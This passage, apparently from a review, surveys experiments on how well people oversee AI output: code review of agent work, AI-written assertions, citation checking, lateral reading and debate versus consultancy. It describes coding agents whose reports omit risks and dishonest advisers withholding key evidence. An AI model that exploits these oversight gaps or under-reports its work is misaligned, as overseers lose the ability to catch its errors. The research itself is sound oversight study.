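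The true number of misreadings could be well above five, however. The faulty code was in the editor in every case, so everyone had some diagnostic evidence available without running anything. Dissanayake and colleagues classified what participants did mainly from their messages, tests and edits. Someone who silently read the faulty line and misunderstood it could have left the same record as someone who never looked at it. The researchers also tracked participants' eyes, but general gaze patterns didn't reliably distinguish participants who caught a defect from those who missed it.

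### Whether the programmers were being sensible

Some participants gave reasons that fit rational inattention. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and so seemed to need less effort. Another accepted the agent's code because doing the work independently would have taken too long. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described similar trade-offs. They checked less when they were rushed, when little depended on the result, or when the system had been doing well. One called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

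But a person who knowingly leaves evidence unexamined should remain unsure what it would have shown. The programmers in the experiment were mostly confident. After each task, they rated their confidence that the final program met all the requirements, and in 79% of the misses they gave a 4 or a 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, at 4.30 against 4.12 in the first three tasks and 4.22 against 3.94 in the last three. One participant explained that when the example tests and the required checks had both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". The ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't show exactly how overconfident people were, but they suggest that many participants treated a pass as much stronger evidence than they should have, given the warning.

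Participants judged how hard they had worked better than they judged whether they had succeeded. They rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed one. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. An overseer's answer to "How carefully did you check this?" may therefore be more useful than their answer to "Are you sure it's right?", at least for comparing reviews by the same person. The ratings did not show which participants were more thorough than others.

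Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have caught a typical defect. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

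Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, since they had already gone beyond the required checks in 92% of cases. Their checks produced evidence that exposed the defect in 57% of cases, up from 42%, although chance could explain that increase. They also became better at recognising what such evidence meant, doing so in 19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15.

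Models of mistaken attention predict an improvement after feedback. The improvement fits less well with the idea that participants had correctly judged further checking to be a waste of time. However, all participants received the feedback and had also practised on three tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. One participant said that failing a task that had seemed to go well suggested there might be "a trap in the questions". People may be less suspicious of an agent they use every day.

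Visible failures may also have made participants more attentive, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the code had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is weak. If it holds up, it suggests that a single success can restore an overseer's trust in a passing check.

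The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the billing defect in 9 of 12 cases, but they fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in only 1 of 12. Average confidence was above 4 for both. Each task involved a single short function that took minutes to review. In a large codebase, reading everything would take far longer, and thinking of the right test would probably be harder too.

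### Judging a single line of code

The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had to decide where to look. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that largely removed the need for that decision. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's output and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope that people will be able to review AI-written assertions instead of reading whole programs. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers saw a series of short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. They could assume that the function itself was right.

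Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not their answers were right.

In one example, the function returned the elements that two lists had in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion did not remove duplicates from the first list. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the right answer is a single 1, but the assertion requires two and raises a false alarm. Of the programmers who saw this assertion, 10% rejected it, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

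A programmer's approval was only weak evidence that an assertion was correct. Programmers approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.45. If half of all assertions are correct, as in the experiment, approval raises the probability that a given one is correct from 50% to only 59%.

The tendency to accept AI-written assertions may be rational. If programmers thought most of them were correct, they should have needed a good reason to reject one. But the programmers were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, which is harder to defend.

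A follow-up suggests why programmers accepted incorrect assertions. Ten more programmers talked through their reasoning on five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an example on which it would fail, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. A programmer with no suspicion has little reason to look for such an example. Assertions were easier to judge when programmers could compare them with the function's description clause by clause.

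Response times also support this. In the main experiment, programmers took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. They didn't have to repair anything, so repair time can't explain this gap, though it might explain the one in *Looks Fine to Me*. When the assertion was correct, right and wrong answers took about the same time.

Kaufman and colleagues also tested something close to the free translation described earlier by adding plain English comments to some assertions. Accurate comments brought no significant improvement over having no comment, even though programmers spent longer on the assertions that had one. Accurate comments should have helped if the effort of reading code were the only obstacle. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required may have done harm. Accuracy was 54% with these incomplete comments and 63%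 with no comment, a difference the researchers treat as only anecdotal, yet programmers were significantly more confident with the incomplete comments.

This result doesn't rule out the possibility that the effort of interpretation matters. An accurate comment explains what the assertion requires, but the programmer still has to compare that with what the function does and think of inputs on which the two might differ. The programmers also had good reason to be wary of the comments, because only one of the four kinds was accurate and nothing indicated which, and checking a comment against the assertion takes effort too.

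This experiment offers stronger evidence of misreading than *Looks Fine to Me* does, because the relevant line was short and in plain view, and the programmers spent more than a minute and a half on it. Neither experiment isolates underweighting in the strict sense, because nobody asked participants how likely the evidence would be if the code were wrong.

### The burden of repeated checks

A programmer who works with an agent all day has to make such judgements repeatedly. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of *When Help Hurts*, by Guangrui Fan and three colleagues, 60 participants did three Python tasks either without AI or with one of three interfaces to the same AI model. The assistance reduced their workload, sped them up and made their code more correct, but it also gave them work to verify. The researchers measured this verification load with an index that combined signs such as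 failed runs, pauses, rewritten code and switches between activities. The index partly accounted for the rise in stress and fatigue from task to task.

This means that the effort of interpreting a log varies, so a log worth reading at nine in the morning may not be worth reading at five, when the reader is tired. But the study measured load and fatigue, and doesn't establish that tired programmers gave less weight to what they read. Some signs in the index are also ambiguous, since a programmer who pauses may be struggling or thinking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed a silent defect and 43% when they missed one.

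*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI assistance increased programmers' workload when they were trying to understand existing code, regardless of the code's size or their level of experience. Its proposed explanation is that programmers had to both understand the code and compare the AI system's account with their own. This need not conflict with Fan's results, since an assistant that writes code does work the programmer would otherwise have to do, while one that explains code gives the programmer an explanation to check in addition to the code.

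### What agents leave out of their reports

Many people who supervise coding agents read the agent's own account of its work instead of the code or the log, and that account can leave out evidence they need. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these accounts omit. The researchers used records of agents working on 37 software problems to write 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. An AI model then answered the questions from different parts of the record.

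| What the model read | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports to the user | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the agent's work | 92.7% |

The agents could answer 93.6% of the questions when asked directly, so the information was available to a supervisor who knew what to ask. But a supervisor needs some hint of a problem before they can ask about it.

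In one case, an agent working on Django, a toolkit for building websites, found a risk in its own fix. On sites with certain kinds of user account, someone who changed their password and then used another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. The agent's progress reports didn't explain this. The model that read the full record could state what would trigger the error, while the model that read only the reports could not. A human supervisor relying on those reports could not have identified the trigger either, even if they had read every word and weighed it perfectly.

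Even for 30 repairs that passed tests hidden from the agent, the gap was still 35 percentage points at the end of the job. It was about as large on questions that two other AI models had judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. The reader was a model rather than a person, so the figures show how much a model could extract from each source. People who are short of time would probably get less out of the full record than the model did.

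Two human annotators examined a sample of the missing information and estimated that 55% to 59% of the gap concerned matters that the reports mentioned in too little detail rather than omitted entirely. One report referred to a test with a fake version of a database program, but didn't identify the two test scripts involved or explain what each one did. A supervisor could fully understand such a sentence and still be unable to tell whether the test was any good.

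Xu and colleagues then added a mention of the missing matter to the reports, which made no detectable difference to the answers. Adding the supporting evidence raised accuracy by 19 percentage points compared with the mention alone, although the researchers knew the right answers when they chose that evidence. When a model that had seen the full record rewrote the reports without changing their total length, accuracy rose by about eight percentage points.

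These results complicate the advice that overseers should read more carefully. Overseers gain little from reading a vague report carefully, and if they turn to the terminal text, they have about four times as much to read. Even if they read it as well as the model did, they still couldn't answer about a quarter of the questions.

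## Fact-checking and source-checking studies

An AI answer that cites its sources gives readers more evidence than a coding agent's vague report, because they can in principle check each claim. They have to open the source, find the relevant passage, and decide whether it supports the claim. Suppose an AI system answers that a medicine is safe during pregnancy and cites a clinical trial. The link works and the trial tested that medicine, but the researchers excluded pregnant women, which a reader would learn only from the methods section. The reader can open the report in a second but may need ten minutes to find the exclusion, and then has to realise that the trial provides little evidence about people it left out.

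Most readers will have formed an impression long before that, from cues such as a professional-looking page, a confident explanation or the link itself. Even an unopened link can be evidence that an answer is right, since a system that invents an answer may be less likely to have a source to offer. But if the system attaches links to nearly everything, right and wrong answers have links about equally often, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the link is little evidence either way.

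### Links that few people check

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured how much the presence of links affects trust. They recruited a representative sample of 4,927 US adults and used text that Google's AI search had produced for nine queries on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some participants saw the text with reference links and others saw it without. Some links were valid and others were broken, wrong or invented. Links raised trust in the text, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones.

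Participants who saw the AI text with links clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw it without links. Some people evidently looked at the sources, but whether the links were valid made no detectable difference to average trust. Perhaps too few people clicked, or those who reached a broken page didn't trust the answer any less.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded whether people checked a chatbot's citations. The 303 participants each asked the chatbot ten of their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Participants only had to hold the mouse over a citation's number to see the web address,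 and they did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%).

This easy check seems to have been useful. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as an answer with no citations (7.55 against 7.73). People who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check, so what they saw may not fully explain their lower trust. Most participants had little reason to check, since they chose the questions themselves and lost nothing by believing a wrong answer. Trusting an answer more because of an unchecked citation is harder to justify, unless experience has shown that answers with citations tend to be better.

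### Reading the passages or reading an explanation

Unlike the experiments above, the study by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had people judge whether particular claims were true. Each of 80 online workers judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection that other people had written to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, averaging 188 words each. A third instead saw a short explanation in which an early, now outdated version of ChatGPT gave its verdict and reasons based on the same passages. A fourth saw both the passages and the explanation, and a fifth saw one ChatGPT argument that the claim was true and another that it was false.

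People with the passages were right 73% of the time and took 2.5 minutes per claim. People with the explanation were right 74% of the time and took one minute. On average, then, reading the harder evidence cost a minute and a half and gained nothing. The averages hide a large difference between claims that ChatGPT got right and claims it got wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
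|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same, they would be more accurate overall with explanations than with passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. A better model would therefore strengthen the case for reading only the explanation. But an overseer's job is to catch the remaining errors, and the passages helped more with that.

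Si and colleagues' participants often said they accepted wrong explanations because the explanations looked convincing, especially when they included quotations, or because the participants knew nothing about the subject. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones rarely aroused suspicion. When participants did reject a wrong explanation, it was most often because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called it false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx, New York. Newer models may not make such obvious mistakes.

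The group with both the passages and the explanation best shows how people weigh hard-to-interpret evidence when they also have an easy cue. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently didn't skip the passages. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. If this gap is real, a fluent explanation made people rely less on the evidence in front of them. With 16 people in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance.

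Some deference to ChatGPT would also have been reasonable. A verdict that is right 78% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, while a person's own reading that is right 73% of the time has one of about 2.7. Someone who knew these figures should usually have sided with ChatGPT when their own reading disagreed with it. They would then have been wrong whenever ChatGPT was, without having underweighted any evidence.

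People also made mistakes with the passages themselves. When members of this group rejected a correct explanation, they had misinterpreted the evidence in 38% of cases and had too little of it in 29%. One person accepted the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, even though they reported finding only a couple of tours in the passages and ChatGPT had concluded that the evidence didn't support the claim.

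### Evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, people opened an AI system's links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues put the evidence in the same window as the AI system's verdict. Each of 208 participants considered eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw whether a language model had judged it true or false, how certain the model was, and two boxes that opened to show the documents it had used. Half of the model's verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

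In this study, by contrast, 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other kind of information. In a pilot, people had focused so much on the documents that they paid little attention to the AI system, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the system.

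The contrast with earlier click rates suggests that much of the neglect of sources comes from the effort of going to another page rather than the effort of understanding the source. The comparison is loose because the tasks also differed, and opening a box doesn't prove that someone read its contents. The evidence was also unusually convenient because the researchers had already chosen two relevant documents, whereas a link often leads to a long page where the reader still has to find the right passage.

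Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2. If half of the verdicts were correct, about 67% of the accepted ones would be. Participants were better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones than the Python programmers in the previous section were with AI-written assertions. But participants' confidence was nearly the same in both cases, averaging about 5.8 out of 7 when the verdict was right and 5.7 when it was wrong.

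Warren and colleagues gave every participant access to the documents, so their study can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have accepted without the documents. They varied the explanation. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty.

| Explanation | Opened every document | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
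|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |

People without an explanation opened more documents, but they accepted wrong verdicts about as often as the two groups with explanations. But the explanations quoted the documents, so those two groups saw some of the evidence without opening anything. The quotations may also be why the explanations did less harm than ChatGPT's did in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Several participants said they had spotted errors by comparing the explanation with the documents.

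Participants who trusted the system more relied less on the evidence and more on the explanations, though the correlations were small (−0.29 and 0.26). Trust may discourage checking, but checking may also reveal errors that reduce trust. Participants looked for easy cues even when they read the documents. Because the researchers had removed the sources' names, some participants judged reliability by whether a document contained statistics.

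### Leaving the page

The strongest case for using simple cues comes from professional fact-checkers. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites while thinking aloud. One task was to compare articles about bullying from two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500, broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools not to single out any group of pupils as at risk of bullying.

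All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College. Seven of the historians commented on the College article's list of references, and one took it as a reason to trust the site. Students mentioned the logo, the layout and the lack of advertisements.

The fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average. They opened new tabs to look up what others had written about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One searched for the College's name after eight seconds on the page. When he returned, he recognised the significance of the advice about not singling anyone out, which he said he would never have understood from the article alone. Some historians never left the page, and those who did took 88 seconds on average.

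In another task, participants had to find out who was behind a website about the minimum wage. A public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the research institute that supposedly produced it. All the fact-checkers discovered the firm's role, taking about three and a half minutes on average. Six historians and 40% of the students also discovered it, but took about twice as long.

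Most of what the fact-checkers left unread on each page wasn't diagnostic, so skipping it doesn't show that they neglected evidence that takes effort to interpret. Suppose 90% of reputable medical sites and 80% of misleading ones list journal references. Seeing a list of references then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in the site's favour, and looking at the list for longer doesn't change that. A newspaper report that a lobbying firm runs the site might be 20 times as likely if the site is misleading, and it takes a minute to find. The fact-checkers spent less effort and reached better conclusions, so their choice was right whether judged by accuracy alone or by accuracy net of effort.

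Fact-checkers were slower than students on one question, which asked who had paid a $1.2 million legal bill in a court case about teachers' jobs. Students found a name in 1 minute 42 seconds on average, and fact-checkers in 2 minutes 8 seconds. The fact-checkers scanned the search results before clicking and confirmed the name in reputable sources, while many students accepted it from a campaigning website. One historian spent nearly three minutes reading the original court document, which never mentioned the funder, so evidence that takes more work to interpret isn't always the evidence an overseer should want.

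These results depend partly on Wineburg and McGrew's scoring, which gave points for identifying who was behind a site and so favoured people who investigate organisations. Knowing who is behind a site doesn't settle whether a particular claim on it is true, since a lobbying firm can publish an accurate figure. The groups were also small, and two of the ten historians worked much as the fact-checkers did.

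### Searches that made false stories more believable

Checking a claim on another page doesn't help if that page repeats the same error. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked thousands of Americans to judge whether popular news articles were true, usually within two or three days of publication. The researchers used professional fact-checkers' verdicts on the same articles as the right answers. In two experiments, they compared people told to search online with people who weren't. In the other three, people judged an article before and after searching. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of people who called an article true.

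| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New articles, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. Same articles months later, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. COVID-19 articles, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. New articles, searches recorded, separate groups | +10.7 | +15.0 |

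Searching generally made people more likely to believe an article, whether it was true or false. In the three before-and-after experiments, belief rose more for false articles than for true ones, though people already believed most true articles from well-known outlets, which left less room for an increase. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

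In the fifth experiment, participants installed software that recorded their Google results. Searches about false articles returned at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true articles. When people pasted in a false article's headline or address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, and searches for famine without that word never did.

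More evidence can make people's judgments worse if they misjudge what it is worth. Unreliable outlets often reuse one another's stories, so five matching reports may all repeat one fabricated story. A reader who treats them as five independent confirmations makes the double-counting error described earlier, on a larger scale. Reliable outlets may not have covered the story at all, and most false stories are never fact-checked, so the reader may see nothing that contradicts it.

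In the recorded searches, an unreliable site was about 2.5 times as likely to appear in the results for a false article as for a true one, so its appearance should have made readers more doubtful. Instead, people who saw more unreliable results were more likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched. They probably didn't recognise the sites as unreliable, in which case they misread the evidence rather than underweighting it.

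People who saw only highly reliable results were about as likely to believe false articles as those who hadn't searched. The reliable results may not have addressed the claim, or people may not have read them or given them enough weight. Since participants chose their own search terms, these comparisons can't establish that the quality of the results affected what they believed.

The right answers were also uncertain, because the fact-checkers agreed only moderately. When Aslett and colleagues kept only articles whose verdict didn't depend on a single fact-checker, the effect had the same direction but was no longer significant in two of four experiments. Searching can also help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching the internet, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already doubted the videos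 before searching, so they may have looked for different things than people inclined to believe a story.

### What professionals do differently

Fact-checkers and lay people can find different evidence with the same search engine. Someone who pastes in a headline mostly finds pages that repeat it, whereas the fact-checkers searched for the organisation behind a page and chose carefully among the results. They also knew which newspapers and websites had a political slant, so they learned more from a short extract in the search results than most people would. This evidence was easier for them to find and interpret.

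The historians evaluate documents for a living, but they scored almost the same as the students on the question about the legal bill, so general expertise in judging sources wasn't enough. They often read for longer than the fact-checkers and learned less, so a reluctance to make an effort doesn't explain their mistakes. They seem to have misjudged which evidence was worth their time, as models of mistaken attention predict. Fact-checkers have a stronger incentive to be right, because they could lose their jobs over errors, but this can't explain why others spent more time on less useful material.

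If the problem is that people don't know where to look, teaching them should help. Maryland Today describes a later study in which McGrew found that 16- and 17-year-old students became better at investigating a website's source after learning the fact-checkers' tactics. Having an AI system do the checking may not teach the same skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which participants discussed news items with a chatbot that could search the web. It found that the conversations corrected beliefs but did not leave participants better at telling true from false.

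Lateral reading is also a limited model for overseeing AI. An agent's log may lack the critics and public history that a news website has, and a reputable source may not support the claim it is cited for. Lateral reading shows whether to trust the source, but someone still has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer. None of these experiments tested whether professionals do that better than other people when an AI system supplies the citation.

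These studies also don't measure underweighting in the strict sense. Warren and colleagues recorded which documents people opened and which verdicts they accepted, but didn't ask how strongly people thought each document supported the claim.

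## Experiments with human judges of AI answers

Some scalable oversight researchers ask people how likely an answer is before and after they see the evidence, so their data come closer to measuring how much weight people give that evidence. In the standard experiment, a judge chooses between two answers to a question but lacks the evidence or expertise to settle it alone. Advisers who know more, either people or AI systems, try to persuade the judge, and some argue for the wrong answer. The researchers know the right answer and score the judge against it.

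The two most common arrangements are debate and consultancy. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. In consultancy, the judge hears only one adviser, who in most experiments has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. A dishonest consultant can withhold the one passage that would settle the question, while an opponent in a debate can quote that passage and explain what it implies. If judges neglect evidence mainly because it takes work to interpret, the opponent's explanation should make them more accurate. But a debate also gives the judge a second argument to assess, and one of the two is misleading.

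### Judges who never saw the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that debate helps human judges on a realistic task. Judges answered difficult questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Debaters could read the story, but judges saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation. Judges could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. Their score rewarded accurate probabilities and fell slightly with each extra round. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both judges and debaters.

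Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that even perfect judging would have reached only about 92.5%, because some questions were flawed. If both answers are equally likely at the start, a judge's verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 5 after a debate and about 3 after a consultancy.

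Judges did better in debates than in consultancies, even though debates revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent with access to the story fails to refute it, so the judge needs fewer quotations. A missing rebuttal takes almost no effort to interpret, and it is evidence for the claim as long as the opponent is competent.

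The researchers also went through the wrong verdicts and recorded why each judge had gone wrong, sometimes giving several reasons. Their percentages imply 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. These were some of the most common reasons:

| Reason for the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
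| Honest adviser failed to present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument for the right answer | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest adviser played on the judge's mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |

Judges in consultancies most often went wrong because they never received the evidence they needed. Only the clear arguments that judges missed, nine in debates and five in consultancies, look like cases where a judge received evidence and it had too little effect. Even in these cases, the judge may have misread the argument, or it may have seemed clearer to a researcher who already knew the answer than to the judge.

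The judges' probabilities are more informative. In 91% of cases, judges started with a probability between 45% and 55%, so their later probabilities reflect almost entirely the weight they gave to what they read. In debates, judges who were less than 90% confident tended to be right more often than they expected. Suppose that judges who say 70% are right 80% of the time. Starting from 50%, the evidence they used justified a move of 1.39 in natural log odds, but they moved only 0.85, which is a weight of about 0.6. This is underweighting in the strict sense, but it applies to the debate as a whole and doesn't show whether the evidence they underweighted was hard to interpret.

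Highly confident judges instead gave the evidence too much weight. Those who were at least 95% confident after a debate were right 88% of the time. They treated the evidence as if it had a likelihood ratio of at least 19, when the right figure was about 7. Some of this gap came from flawed questions, which nobody could reliably answer as expected. In consultancies, judges were overconfident at lower levels of confidence too. Their confident mistakes and the penalty for extra rounds lowered their scores so much that the average judge would have done better by stating 50% at the start and stopping.

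Debate gave no such advantage when OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and 74% when it argued for a right one, perhaps because they could spot its clumsy lies. These results are a poor guide to current models, which are much better at arguing.

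### Why earlier debates had not helped

Two earlier experiments with the same kind of story had found no benefit from arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question, with access to the whole story. In one condition, workers saw only the story. In a second, they also saw short quotations that writers had chosen to support each answer. In a third, they saw a written argument for each answer as well. The quotations made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Workers who said they had read the quotations did better than those who hadn't, but there was no significant difference between those who said they had read the arguments and those who hadn't. A quarter said they mistrusted the arguments.

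The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added rebuttals and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. The 16 judges were those who had performed best in a pilot. They answered correctly 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% with arguments as well, and 72.2% after also reading the rebuttals. None of these differences was statistically significant. Judges could decline to answer, and the arguments still didn't help when the researchers gave them a stronger incentive to decline if unsure.

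Lack of time doesn't fully explain these results. In pilot tests of the single-turn design, varying the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference. The number of rounds doesn't seem to fully explain them either. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used AI models as judges, accuracy was about the same after one round of debate as after two.

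The choice of comparison probably matters more. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, people who saw no arguments already had the story and quotations from both sides, so the arguments could add only interpretation. In a consultancy run by Michael and colleagues, the judge saw only what one possibly dishonest consultant chose to reveal. Replacing the consultant with two debaters therefore gave the judge new evidence as well as help understanding it.

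The experiment with AI judges helps to separate these two benefits, because it included a condition in which judges read an argument for each answer but neither adviser responded to the other:

| What the AI judge read | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Separate arguments for both answers | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage on easy questions and more than half of it on hard ones. People may respond differently, but this pattern would explain why Parrish and colleagues found that arguments added so little.

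Michael and colleagues' participants had other advantages. They could question the debaters, most of whom had experience of competitive debate, and could extend a debate by further rounds if they were still unsure. Neither research team tested these features separately, so the effect of each is unknown.

The experiments by Parrish and colleagues also weaken the view that the effort of interpreting evidence is the main obstacle. Judges were given arguments that interpreted the quotations for them, and this didn't help. When an explanation may be dishonest, the judge has to check it as well as the evidence, just as the Python programmers in an earlier section had to check comments that might be wrong.

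### Consulting a model that is usually right

An adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time is a useful worst case, but many AI systems are right much more often. If a system is right 75% of the time, an overseer who always agrees with it will be right 75% of the time without reading any evidence. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could do better than always agreeing.

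In their first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first guess and a probability, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot, for as long as they liked. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers.

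Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had read arguments for both answers reached 73%, and the others 69%. The difference between the two groups' overall gains was not significant. However, the group with arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong, according to an analysis the researchers hadn't planned.

The probabilities suggest why. An answer from a source that is right 75% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 3, which should shift a person's log odds by 1.10 (using natural logarithms). Participants who didn't see the arguments shifted 1.60 towards the model's answer on average, and those who did shifted 1.07. The comparison is rough, because participants didn't know the exact accuracy figure and could learn more from the conversation, but it suggests that people gave the model's opinion too much weight unless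 they had also seen the case against it. Deferring to the model still helped on most questions, and the final probabilities of the group without arguments were closer to the truth overall.

Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had originally been wrong. In 40 of those 72, they drew contradictory statements from the model or combined its replies to work out the answer. In 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. An overseer can't rely on a model to contradict itself if it makes consistent mistakes or is deliberately deceptive.

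The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions from similar fields. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%.

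People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among the later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people may have become more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. But a wrong answer can contain many true statements, so finding support for one may be almost as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

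Confirmation bias is one possible explanation. Another is that people didn't find the evidence that contradicted the answer, or misunderstood it. Experts thought that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one question on its list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But they considered only about 40% of all the questions useful, so following the list could also waste time.

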